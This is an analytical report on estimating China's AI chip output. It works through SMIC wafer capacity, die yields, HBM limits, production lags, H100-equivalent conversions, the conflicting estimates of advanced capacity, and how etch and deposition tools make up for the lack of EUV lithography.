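# Estimating China's AI chip output from wafers, tools, yield and competing demand

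## What must an analyst know to estimate a country's AI chip output?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones. China's leading designer is Huawei, which calls its accelerators Ascend. Huawei's main manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The United States restricts the sale to China of the most powerful accelerators and of many machines needed to make them, so China's supply of computing power depends heavily on what its own factories can produce.

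Nobody outside the factories that make China's AI chips has audited their output, so analysts estimate it from things they can partly observe, such as factory capacity, tool purchases, teardowns of finished chips and suppliers' revenues. Most of the "actual" figures that people later check these estimates against are also estimates.

### From blank wafer to finished package

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable accelerator in 2025, starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across. In a chip factory, or fab, lithography machines project a pattern onto the wafer with light, etch tools remove material along the pattern, and deposition tools add thin films. The fab repeats this cycle many times until the wafer carries a complete set of transistors and wiring. The process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, determines how fine the pattern can be. Node names like "7 nm" now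 refer to a class of density, not the size of any particular part of the transistor. SMIC's best processes belong roughly to the 7 nm class. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, the process that Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for its newest chips fits about twice as many transistors into the same area.

The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles called dies. The manufacturer tests the dies, cuts the wafer apart and discards those that don't work. A 910C needs two working logic dies, which do the computing, of roughly 665 mm² each. Designers join dies like this because a single die can't be much larger than 850 mm².

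An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply data to the logic dies. Memory companies make these dies on separate wafers in separate fabs. The 910C has 128 GB of HBM, in eight stacks of 16 GB. A packaging plant mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, then assembles and tests the finished accelerator.

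Lithography is only one of the limits on China's AI chip output. It gets much of the public attention because export controls keep the most advanced machines out of the country, so SMIC has to rely on multi-patterning, which prints one fine layer through several rounds of exposure, etch and deposition. But a fab with enough lithography machines can still lack other tools. Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, cites industry sources of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who said that SMIC overcame a key 7 nm bottleneck by acquiring American deposition and other equipment. Defects can also ruin a large share of the dies, and good dies can go unused for lack of memory. Other customers may also take the wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*,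 describe a contest for SMIC's lines in which Ascend orders are not guaranteed to win.

### The output equation

The steps above turn into a product of a few numbers:

Accelerators per year = 12 × wafer starts per month × allocation share × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

- Wafer starts per month is the number of 300 mm wafers that the country's fabs begin processing each month on nodes good enough for accelerators.
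- Allocation share is the fraction of those wafers that goes to accelerators and not to phone, laptop, server or other chips.
- Dies per wafer is how many whole dies fit on the disc, which depends mostly on how large the designer made them.
- Die yield is the share of those dies that work well enough to use.
- Dies per package is the number of compute dies in one accelerator.
- Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that still work once dies and memory are joined.

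Memory also limits output. However many logic dies are available, the number of accelerators made per year can't exceed the number of HBM stacks available that year, divided by the stacks each package needs, times the packaging yield. The packaging yield applies here too because a failed package can waste the memory in it.

Suppose a hypothetical country starts 1,000 suitable wafers a month and uses half of them for accelerators, or 6,000 wafers a year. At 60 dies per wafer and a die yield of 50%, those wafers give 180,000 working dies. With two dies per package, that is enough for 90,000 attempted packages, and a packaging yield of 90% leaves 81,000 accelerators. But if the country can get only 400,000 HBM stacks and each package needs eight, it can attempt only 50,000 packages and finish 45,000 accelerators. Doubling the wafer starts would then produce only more unused dies, because memory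 is the binding constraint, the input that limits total output.

The binding constraint on chip output can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the supplies of four American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Packaging limited their production in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory did. Through both years they used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phone and PC chips. An analyst who looked only at logic wafers would therefore have missed what was limiting production. Epoch AI also names HBM as the binding constraint for Huawei in 2026.

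An analyst can also run the equation backwards when companies disclose enough about their sales. For the four American designers, Epoch AI starts with estimated chip sales and uses die sizes, yields and memory per chip to calculate the wafers, packaging capacity and HBM those chips must have used. It can then check the results against independent estimates of what suppliers made, since a chip count that requires more memory than existed must be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that the chip count alone doesn't show which input limited production, because two accelerators can differ a lot in die size and memory. This method is much weaker for Huawei, because Epoch AI has no company sales figures and takes its Ascend volumes from other analysts.

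### Capacity, production and shipments

Reports on Chinese chips often give a single large number for "output". That number may refer to any of several stages of production, and the figures differ enough between stages to change the conclusion.

Installed capacity is what a fab could process if its tools ran full. Wafers started is what it does process. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, as James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports. (That average includes SMIC's older processes, so it doesn't give the rate on the advanced lines.)

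Overlooking the date of a capacity figure causes a larger error than overlooking idle tools, at least while an industry is growing. Capacity figures usually describe the end of a year. Estimates that Epoch AI collected put TSMC's main accelerator packaging line at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it averaged about 54,000 wafers a month during 2025, and multiplying the December figure by twelve would overstate the year's total by about 30%.

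An analyst must also know how many dies go into each accelerator. JP Morgan estimated in 2025 that Chinese fabs would make 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for Huawei that year. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* treats this as close to the number of processors Huawei would get, though it notes that the bank was counting at the wafer stage. That works for the older Ascend 910B, which has one such die. The 910C has two, so if every die went into a 910C, Huawei would get at most 325,000 accelerators, before any packaging losses.

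Some good dies are never packaged into finished chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an unusually detailed forecast published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis in September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends, some of them with dies from TSMC, because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The same forecast therefore supports an output figure of about 1.5 million Ascends if one counts how many SMIC's dies could supply, or about 0.8 million if one counts units shipped. Both figures are estimates made before the year ended.

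Finished packages can also sit in a warehouse before they are sold. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer listed in Shanghai, is unusual in reporting both production and sales. Its annual report for 2025, which Epoch AI uses, lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold. Both totals cover all its products, including cheap chips for small devices, not just accelerators. Once a unit ships, the customer still has to install it in a data centre before it can run.

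### The delay from wafer to chip

A wafer takes months to become an accelerator, so some of the wafers started each year count toward the next year's output. Epoch AI assumes five months from wafer start to finished chip. It applies that lag to the memory wafers of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, because it estimates Huawei's output from HBM supply. JP Morgan gives a longer figure of roughly eight months for an Ascend made by SMIC. 3DTested splits this into about six months for the wafer and two for packaging and module assembly.

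Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* compares the eight months with about three at TSMC for similar nodes. Three months is probably too short for TSMC. 3DTested's breakdown puts TSMC's wafer stage at 90 to 100 days and its advanced packaging at another 30 to 60, or four to five months in all. SMIC's delay seems to come mainly from the wafer stage, which takes about twice as long as TSMC's. Multi-patterning is the usual explanation, but it can't be the only cause, because TSMC's original 7 nm process also did without the most advanced lithography and was not that slow. SMIC may also have fewer good scanners or a less efficient fab.

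With an eight-month delay, Ascends produced in 2026 come from SMIC wafers started between about May 2025 and April 2026. With a five-month delay, they come from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026. The delay hardly matters when production is steady, but it greatly affects estimates when production is growing fast. CXMT's HBM lines, for example, were expected to grow from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. In a correction, Epoch AI treated these figures as year-end rates and added a five-month lag. These timing changes alone cut its estimate of what Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

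### From units to computing power

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a count of units is a poor measure of what a country can do with them. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. The H100 first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated 8-bit throughput by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. For the 910C, which doesn't support the relevant 8-bit format, it compares 16-bit ratings.

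On this scale, a 910C counts for about 0.8 of an H100, and its successor, the Ascend 950, for only about 0.5. The newer chip scores lower partly because Huawei gave it much smaller dies, probably to lose fewer of them to defects. Unit counts and computing power can therefore grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 total at about 800,000 Ascends, or 530,000 H100-equivalents. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million units, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, an increase of almost 90% in units but only about two thirds in computing power.

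Converting chips to H100-equivalents ignores memory, networking and software. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but generous memory bandwidth. It therefore scores badly in H100-equivalents, although it is arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users. The unit is better for comparing chips' strength in training than in everyday use.

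An analyst must also distinguish yearly production from the stock of computing power that a country's firms can use, which includes chips from earlier years, imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) finds much smaller gaps because it compares the total stock of computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms.

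Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much the projected American lead depends on the estimate of China's chip production. If Washington enforces strict controls, closing off smuggling and the renting of American chips abroad and withdrawing Nvidia's licences to sell the H200 to China, the lead reaches 12-fold in 2027. By 2030 it is 17-fold if China's own chip production ramps up weakly and 5-fold if the ramp is strong. If Washington instead takes a transactional line and lets Chinese firms rent computing power through American cloud companies, the lead peaks at 7-fold in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5-fold with a weak ramp or 3-fold with a strong one.

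In these scenarios, which are not forecasts, strict controls with a strong Chinese ramp produce the same 5-fold lead in 2030 as the transactional policy with a weak ramp. Rhodium Group's numbers imply that under strict controls, the lead is 3.4 times as large with a weak ramp as with a strong one. When the ramp is weak, choosing strict controls over the transactional policy increases the lead by the same factor.

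## How many advanced wafers can Chinese fabs process each month?

Published estimates of China's advanced capacity around the start of 2026 run from under 20,000 wafers a month to about 50,000. "Advanced" here means 7 nm-class processes and better, which in China are mainly SMIC's N+2 and N+3. Because the number of logic dies scales with wafer starts, the 2.5-fold disagreement carries through to estimates of die output. Outsiders can't easily resolve it, because SMIC does nearly all of the country's advanced production and publishes only its total capacity, without breaking out 7 nm.

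### What SMIC's accounts reveal

SMIC could process 1,116,800 wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, measured in 8-inch equivalents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's analysis of the company's results, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) counts each 12-inch (300 mm) wafer as 2.25 8-inch wafers, so the total is about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. Most of these wafers carry older products such as power-management chips and display drivers.

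TrendForce reported that SMIC's total capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.059 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or about 471,000 12-inch wafers. An advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers would be a little under 10% of that, and 20,000 would be a little over 4%. The two estimates differ by only about 5% of SMIC's total, so an analyst can't use the total to determine which is right.

SMIC's breakdowns of wafer revenue by region, wafer size and application don't help much either. Its 12-inch wafers brought in 77.4% of wafer revenue in the first half of 2026, but they include 28 nm and other mature processes. The five applications are smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connectivity, and industrial and automotive. There is no data-centre category, so revenue from Ascend dies must be counted in one of these five. The company's list of current research projects includes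 nothing more advanced than 28 nm.

SMIC doesn't explicitly describe any of its facilities as advanced, according to an executive with direct knowledge of the matter cited in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. This is probably deliberate, because SMIC has been on a US trade blacklist since 2020.

The company-wide figures can still limit estimates of new advanced capacity. SMIC's total capacity grew by about 111,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in 2025, or 49,000 12-inch wafers. In the first nine months of 2026 it grew by another 26,000 12-inch wafers a month. SMIC's new advanced lines can't add up to more than this unless it converted older lines or built fabs that its accounts leave out. Patel and colleagues' SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC will add 15,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 is within the limit, but advanced lines would have to make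 up a large share of the total growth.

There is some reason to doubt that they did. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, attributed the company's strong third quarter to AI-related demand for BCD chips, specialty memory and controllers, as reported by Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. BCD is a type of process used for power management, and the BCD project on 12-inch-era technology in SMIC's research list is at 90 nm. So a company can grow quickly on the AI boom without making more accelerators. (SMIC also has every reason not to mention accelerators to the press, so Zhao's account is only weak evidence about the advanced lines.)

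In principle, wafer prices could also be used to estimate advanced output. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $2,270 per 12-inch wafer. Advanced wafers should sell for much more. At a hypothetical price of $8,000 per advanced wafer, SMIC's other wafers would have to average about $2,000 if it sold 20,000 advanced wafers a month, but only about $1,400 if it sold 60,000. An analyst with reliable prices for SMIC's older processes could tell these cases apart, but SMIC doesn't publish prices by process, and it was raising some of them during 2026.

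Capital spending is even harder to interpret. SMIC spent $8.1 billion in 2025 and planned about the same for 2026, without separating advanced lines from older ones. The delay between spending and new capacity also varies. SMIC warned in February 2026 that equipment it had already acquired might not become full production capacity that year, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. In the third quarter, SMIC cut capital spending by 40% from the previous quarter, yet capacity grew slightly faster.

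In the same quarter, SMIC invested $1.3 billion in associates it didn't name (companies it holds a stake in but doesn't control). If any of that money is paying for fabs, the wafers they make would probably not appear in SMIC's total. But some of the associates are investment funds, so the money may have nothing to do with fabs.

### Buildings, tools and insiders

Analysts can supplement the accounts with evidence from the fabs themselves. Satellite images show when a building goes up, and permits or environmental filings may give its floor area or planned capacity. Cleanroom area sets a rough upper limit on monthly output. If comparable fabs need 1,000 to 1,500 m² of cleanroom for every thousand wafers a month, a hypothetical fab with 40,000 m² has room for about 27,000 to 40,000 wafers a month. SMIC's advanced lines probably need more space per wafer than TSMC's, because multi-patterning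 sends each wafer through more tools.

This method works best for a new site with one purpose. It works badly when a company puts an advanced line into an existing fab, because the building looks the same from above whether the tools inside make 28 nm or 7 nm chips. A new building can also stand half empty for years. Patel and colleagues mention massive cleanroom construction in Huawei's network of fabs, which is good evidence of ambition but doesn't establish how many wafers the fabs can process.

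Tool deliveries are a better guide to what a fab can make, but a production line needs a complete set of tools. Zhao told analysts that SMIC had bought some key equipment early and might not yet have the supporting equipment, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Counting only the key tools could therefore overstate how many working lines SMIC has.

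The remaining sources are insiders, who may know the answer. Their numbers are hard to check, and readers rarely learn whether "capacity" meant tools in place, wafers started or wafers finished. Several articles may also repeat a single insider report. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) and Tom's Hardware both repeat Nikkei Asia's figure of under 20,000 but add no sources of their own for it, so all three articles rely on the same two people.

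### The current estimates

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give the highest estimate specific to SMIC's advanced lines: capacity at 7 nm and below of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this conservative. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis model in which SMIC approaches 50,000 a month in 2025, across fabs in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing.

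Nikkei Asia reported in February 2026 that China's total output of advanced wafers was under 20,000, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years. The article doesn't give the period, but other outlets read it as wafers a month, the only reading that makes much sense. UBS put the figure at 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026, in a client note quoted by Tom's Hardware.

| Source | Published | What the figure covers | Wafers a month |
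| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 by end-2025; forecasts of 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | China's output at the 7 nm or even 5 nm "performance level" | Under 20,000; goal of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | Early 2026 | "Capacity expansion" of several "advanced" fabs | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |

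The UBS figures are hard to interpret because "capacity expansion" could mean either the capacity that fabs add each year or the total they reach. Tom's Hardware reads the figures as totals for everything at 22/28 nm and below, which would leave SMIC's 7 nm lines with considerably less than 30,000 wafers a month. The figures seem too low for such a broad category, given that SMIC alone can process nearly half a million 12-inch equivalents a month and earns most of its revenue from 12-inch wafers.

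Reading the figures as yearly additions fits better with a target UBS also mentions, of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. Additions of 30,000–50,000 and then 50,000–60,000 would bring China much of the way to that target by the end of 2026. But adding 50,000 or more in 2026 would exceed the 40,000 that SMIC expected to add across all its processes, so UBS would have to be counting other companies' fabs, converted lines or processes older than 7 nm. On either reading, the UBS figures don't resolve the disagreement between SemiAnalysis and Nikkei Asia.

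### Why the estimates disagree

The SemiAnalysis and Nikkei Asia figures are for nearly the same date but differ by more than a factor of two. Differences in definition explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Nikkei Asia's figure is smaller than SemiAnalysis's, even though it covers all of China and SemiAnalysis's covers only SMIC. This difference in coverage makes the gap harder to explain.

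The choice of processes doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two estimates either. Sources disagree on what to call N+3, the newer process SMIC uses for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip and latest Ascend chips. Some of Nikkei Asia's sources describe SMIC's newest technology as 5 nm-like. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of the phone chip and calls the process 7 nm-class. *The Chip Insider*, from the chip-teardown firm TechInsights, treats it as SMIC's third generation of 7 nm. These labels would matter if an estimate counted only "5 nm" wafers or only "7 nm" ones. But both estimates are described as covering 7 nm and anything better, so both should include N+3.

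Idle tools could account for more of the gap, since SemiAnalysis estimates capacity and Nikkei Asia reports output. But SMIC ran at 95.7% of capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, which left room for only about 20,000 more 12-inch wafers a month across the company. Even if all of that unused capacity had been on the advanced lines, they would still have been processing about 25,000 wafers a month out of a possible 45,000.

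Timing explains a bit more of the gap between the two estimates. SMIC takes about six months to finish an advanced wafer, according to 3DTested's breakdown, so wafers that came out in February 2026 went in around August 2025. If advanced capacity doubled steadily over 2025, from 22,500 to 45,000, it would have been about 36,000 in August. SMIC's utilisation that quarter was 95.8% of 1.02 million 8-inch equivalents, according to *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*, which left capacity for about 19,000 12-inch wafers unused. If all of that unused capacity was advanced, SMIC would have started about 17,000 advanced wafers, and the two estimates agree.

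This requires nearly all of SMIC's idle capacity to be on its advanced lines. That's possible because new lines are hard to run, but customers also want those lines most. Liang and Li counted 15 chipmakers competing for them in July 2026. It seems more likely that the sources disagree about how many lines work. SemiAnalysis may be counting tools that SMIC hasn't yet turned into complete lines, or Nikkei Asia's sources may have had an old figure, or one for only some of the fabs. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so the rest of the calculation should use the whole range of about 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025.

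The range for late 2026 is wider. SMIC's total capacity grew by 26,000 wafers a month in the first nine months of the year. Its advanced capacity could therefore have reached at most 46,000 if it started the year at 20,000, or 71,000 if it started at 45,000, again leaving aside conversions and fabs outside the accounts. The true figure is probably well below the relevant maximum, since SMIC was expanding older processes too. Both SemiAnalysis's forecast of 60,000 for 2026 and a figure below 30,000 remain possible.

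Idle capacity can explain much less of the gap by the third quarter. Utilisation reached 97.3%, so no more than about 13,000 12-inch wafers a month of capacity went unused across the whole company. According to Ma, Zhao described an industry consensus that 2027 will bring a severe capacity crunch. The high utilisation and the expected crunch suggest that customers will take whatever SMIC can make, but they don't show how much of it is 7 nm.

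### Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs

Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker, may soon join SMIC in producing advanced wafers. In early 2026 it was preparing a 7 nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources. Its contract-manufacturing business, Huali, planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. Three of the sources said Huawei was helping with the process, and one said Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC, was using the line for test chips.

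It is fairly certain that the project exists. Within weeks, the US Commerce Department wrote to the toolmakers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to restrict shipments to two Hua Hong sites, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). The sites were Fab 6 and Fab 8a. Fab 8a isn't listed on Huali's website, and sources believed it was still under construction. American officials thought the two sites might be involved in making China's most advanced chips. Their action supports the Reuters account because officials may have information that journalists lack, although they could also have been acting on similar rumours.

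The volume is much less certain. Reuters couldn't determine how efficiently Hua Hong could make 7 nm chips or whose equipment it relied on, and making test chips is far from mass production. The letters came when Huali still had most of a year left to carry out its plan, though TrendForce notes that Hua Hong might replace the blocked tools with ones from Chinese or other foreign suppliers. In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Even if Huali met its plan, a few thousand wafers would be small compared with SMIC's capacity and well within the error of the SMIC estimates. Huali's capacity would matter more later, since Huawei reportedly plans to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

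Huawei's own fabs could change the total more, but the evidence about them is weaker. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates several fabs through other companies. They cite reporting that these fabs could together produce more than SMIC by 2026, and they point to Huawei's multibillion-dollar tool purchases. Their figure of 45,000 excludes these fabs, so any wafers the fabs produce would add to it.

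Later reporting describes much smaller operations. According to Nikkei Asia, PengXinWei, in southern China, had become a key research base for Huawei's chips, with pilot lines for test production. Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, founded only in late 2023 and backed by Huawei and the Dongguan city government, was aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. JHICC, a former memory maker, let Chinese companies test new tools and materials on a working line.

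None of these descriptions amounts to mass production of advanced logic. Huawei still relied on SMIC for all its high-volume chips in September 2025, according to SemiAnalysis itself, and the reported plan to move Ascends to Hua Hong would be odd if Huawei already had large advanced fabs. A secret fab could be running at volume, and Huawei has strong reasons to hide one, but a reasonable estimate for 2026 gives these fabs little or no volume. They could add meaningful output in 2027 and later, so a forecast that covers only SMIC could be too low for those years.

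### What the official targets are worth

China's reported targets are far above any estimate of present capacity. Nikkei Asia's sources said the goal was to reach 100,000 wafers a month between early 2027 and early 2028, and one mentioned adding another 500,000 by 2030. UBS's industry contacts gave a figure of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. Even the targets are uncertain, because these figures come from anonymous sources and a bank's client note. They may also cover different sets of processes.

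These targets are demanding compared with SMIC's growth. SMIC added about 8,000 to 9,000 12-inch wafers a month in each of the first three quarters of 2026, which points to about 35,000 for the year across all processes. Even if all growth at that pace went to advanced wafers, SMIC would need more than a year and a half to reach 100,000 from a starting point of 45,000, and more than two years from 20,000. Other companies could contribute, and SMIC could convert older lines, but the goal looks very hard to reach on time if Nikkei Asia's starting figure is right. Adding 500,000 would mean building roughly as much capacity as SMIC has in total in about four years, all of it at 7 nm or better.

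High targets like these make it more likely that new fabs will be built and that Chinese companies will buy every suitable tool they can get, because the government can direct money, land and companies towards them. Nikkei Asia's sources say, for example, that Hua Hong joined the push because central and local governments demanded it. The targets are much less informative about wafer output, because a government order can't supply the foreign tools that SMIC has trouble buying. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that expanding very quickly remains challenging with so many equipment restrictions in place.

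A target is therefore more useful as a scenario than as a forecast. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), for example, examines whether China could compete in data-centre chips if foundries such as SMIC doubled their wafer capacity. An analyst can likewise treat 100,000 wafers a month as a scenario and base the central forecast on tools and recent growth.

SMIC's guidance deserves more weight because it covers a single year and comes from people who know what they have ordered. In February 2026, Zhao expected the company to add capacity for around 40,000 12-inch-equivalent wafers a month by the end of the year. By September it had added 26,000, and at that pace it would end the year about 5,000 short.

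## Can purchases of etch and deposition tools reveal a fab's capacity?

A fab can't process more wafers than its tools can handle, so a full list of SMIC's tools would settle much of the disagreement about its advanced capacity. Outsiders have only import totals, toolmakers' revenues and a few estimates of what individual companies spent. These figures are compatible with any advanced capacity from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, but they help show which tools could limit growth.

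### How etch and deposition make up for a weaker scanner

A lithography machine, or scanner, prints its pattern only into a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. An etch tool then transfers the pattern into the film underneath, usually with a plasma that removes the film where the coating doesn't cover it. Most deposition tools use chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react at the wafer's surface to form a solid. A slower variant, atomic layer deposition, coats vertical walls as evenly as flat surfaces.

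The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

Smallest pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k₁, which can't go below 0.25, stands for everything else about the process. SMIC's best scanners come from the Dutch company ASML and use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nm, with a layer of water under the lens that raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The pitch limit for these "immersion" scanners is therefore about 71 nm in theory and roughly 76 nm in practice.

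Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nm and can print lines about 30 nm apart. Only ASML sells them, and export controls have kept them out of China. Since a 7 nm-class chip has some lines just 30 to 40 nm apart, SMIC has to use multi-patterning. The usual way to halve the pitch is self-aligned double patterning:

1. The fab deposits a hard film that will hold the final pattern, then a sacrificial film on top.
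2. It exposes the wafer and etches the sacrificial film into ridges.
3. It deposits a thin, even film over the ridges.
4. It etches straight down, which clears the flat surfaces but leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge.
5. It etches away the ridges. Two walls now stand where each ridge was.
6. It etches the hard film, using the walls as a mask.
7. It exposes and etches once more to cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

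Quadruple patterning uses the first set of walls to make a second set of ridges, then builds walls on those. That takes two more depositions and three more etches.

| Method | Finest pitch with an immersion scanner | Exposures | Depositions | Etches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single exposure | About 76 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double patterning, one cut | About 38 nm | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Quadruple patterning, one cut | About 19 nm | 2 | 5 | 8 |

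These counts leave out cleaning, inspection and the extra cuts that real processes often need. But they show that quadruple patterning mainly adds etch and deposition steps, which go from 2 to 13, while exposures only double.

Only the finest layers need this treatment. Suppose a chip has ten of them, and a fab without EUV makes two by quadruple patterning and eight by double patterning. It needs 56 etches and 34 depositions for those layers, where a fab that could print each one in a single EUV exposure would need 10 of each. If the rest of the chip takes 100 etches and 100 depositions, the fab without EUV does about 40% more etching and 20% more deposition per wafer. (The true gap is probably smaller, since fabs with EUV still use multi-patterning on some layers.)

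### Turning tools into wafers

For each type of tool, the calculation is:

Wafers per month = tools × hours running per month × wafers per hour ÷ passes per wafer

A pass is one trip through one type of tool. Every wafer has to go through every type, so the lowest result sets the fab's capacity.

Every input in the example below is an illustrative assumption. The numbers of etch and deposition passes roughly match those for the hypothetical chip above, and each tool runs 600 of the month's 730 hours.

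| Tool type | Tools | Wafers per hour | Passes per wafer | Wafers per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion scanners | 10 | 200 | 40 | 30,000 |
| Etch | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20,000 |
| Deposition | 130 | 40 | 130 | 24,000 |

Etch limits this fab to 20,000 wafers a month. With 25 more etch tools it could etch 25,000, but deposition would then limit its output to 24,000. If it bought 25 more deposition tools instead, its capacity would stay at 20,000.

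The estimate is sensitive to inputs that outsiders don't know well. Suppose an analyst has counted the etch tools exactly but knows only that each wafer needs 120 to 200 passes and that each tool handles 40 to 60 wafers an hour. The etch limit could then be from 12,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. That 2.5-fold range is as wide as the disagreement over SMIC that the method is meant to resolve.

The calculation can still show when a type of tool is probably not scarce. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a commentary on the technology behind the export controls, estimates that China has about 350 advanced lithography tools in operation. On the assumptions above, one scanner supports 3,000 advanced wafers a month, so even 50,000 wafers a month would need only 17 scanners. If SMIC's scanners were a quarter as productive, it would need 67, still less than a fifth of the total. Most of the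 350 must be making older chips or memory.

So China probably has enough immersion scanners for its advanced output, though some of the 350 may not align patterns accurately enough for multi-patterning, and those that do may be in the wrong fabs. The main constraints from lithography are how fine a pattern China can print and how many other steps it must add to do so.

### Dividing spending by the cost of a line

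A cruder method divides equipment spending by the cost of equipping a line for 1,000 wafers a month, without counting individual tools. It is popular for quick estimates because it needs only two numbers.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei's network of fabs spent $7.3 billion on wafer-fab equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. If a 7 nm-class line costs $150–250 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity (again an assumption), that spending would equip lines for about 29,000 to 49,000 wafers a month. The upper figure is more than SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025.

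Nobody has found output near that scale. Most tools bought in 2024 should have been running by 2026, but Huawei's known fabs were still doing pilot work and research then. Some of the money probably went elsewhere, since Patel and colleagues write that Huawei also wants to make its own memory and packaging, and that it buys some tools to take apart and copy. Huawei's toolmaking company, SiCarrier, had recently raised $2.8 billion when they wrote.

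The $7.3 billion figure is also less certain than it looks. SemiAnalysis first published it in the autumn of 2024, so part of it was a forecast. It was 27% more than the year before, which implies about $5.7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion over the two years. The same article elsewhere puts Huawei's tool purchases at "over $9B", but the two totals may cover different companies or periods.

### The national data

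China's customs records are the best public source on tool purchases. *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), by the Washington think tank Silverado, uses them to show that China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, up 4% from 2024. Lithography was the largest category. Japan and the Netherlands supplied the most, followed by Singapore and the United States. The US share fell from 23% in 2016 to 9% in 2025.

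That 9% understates how much China depends on American companies. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains, in a discussion of server trade, that Chinese customs officials record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where they send it. An etch tool that an American company builds in Singapore therefore counts as Singaporean in the Chinese data. Other countries' reported exports to China also won't add up to China's own import total.

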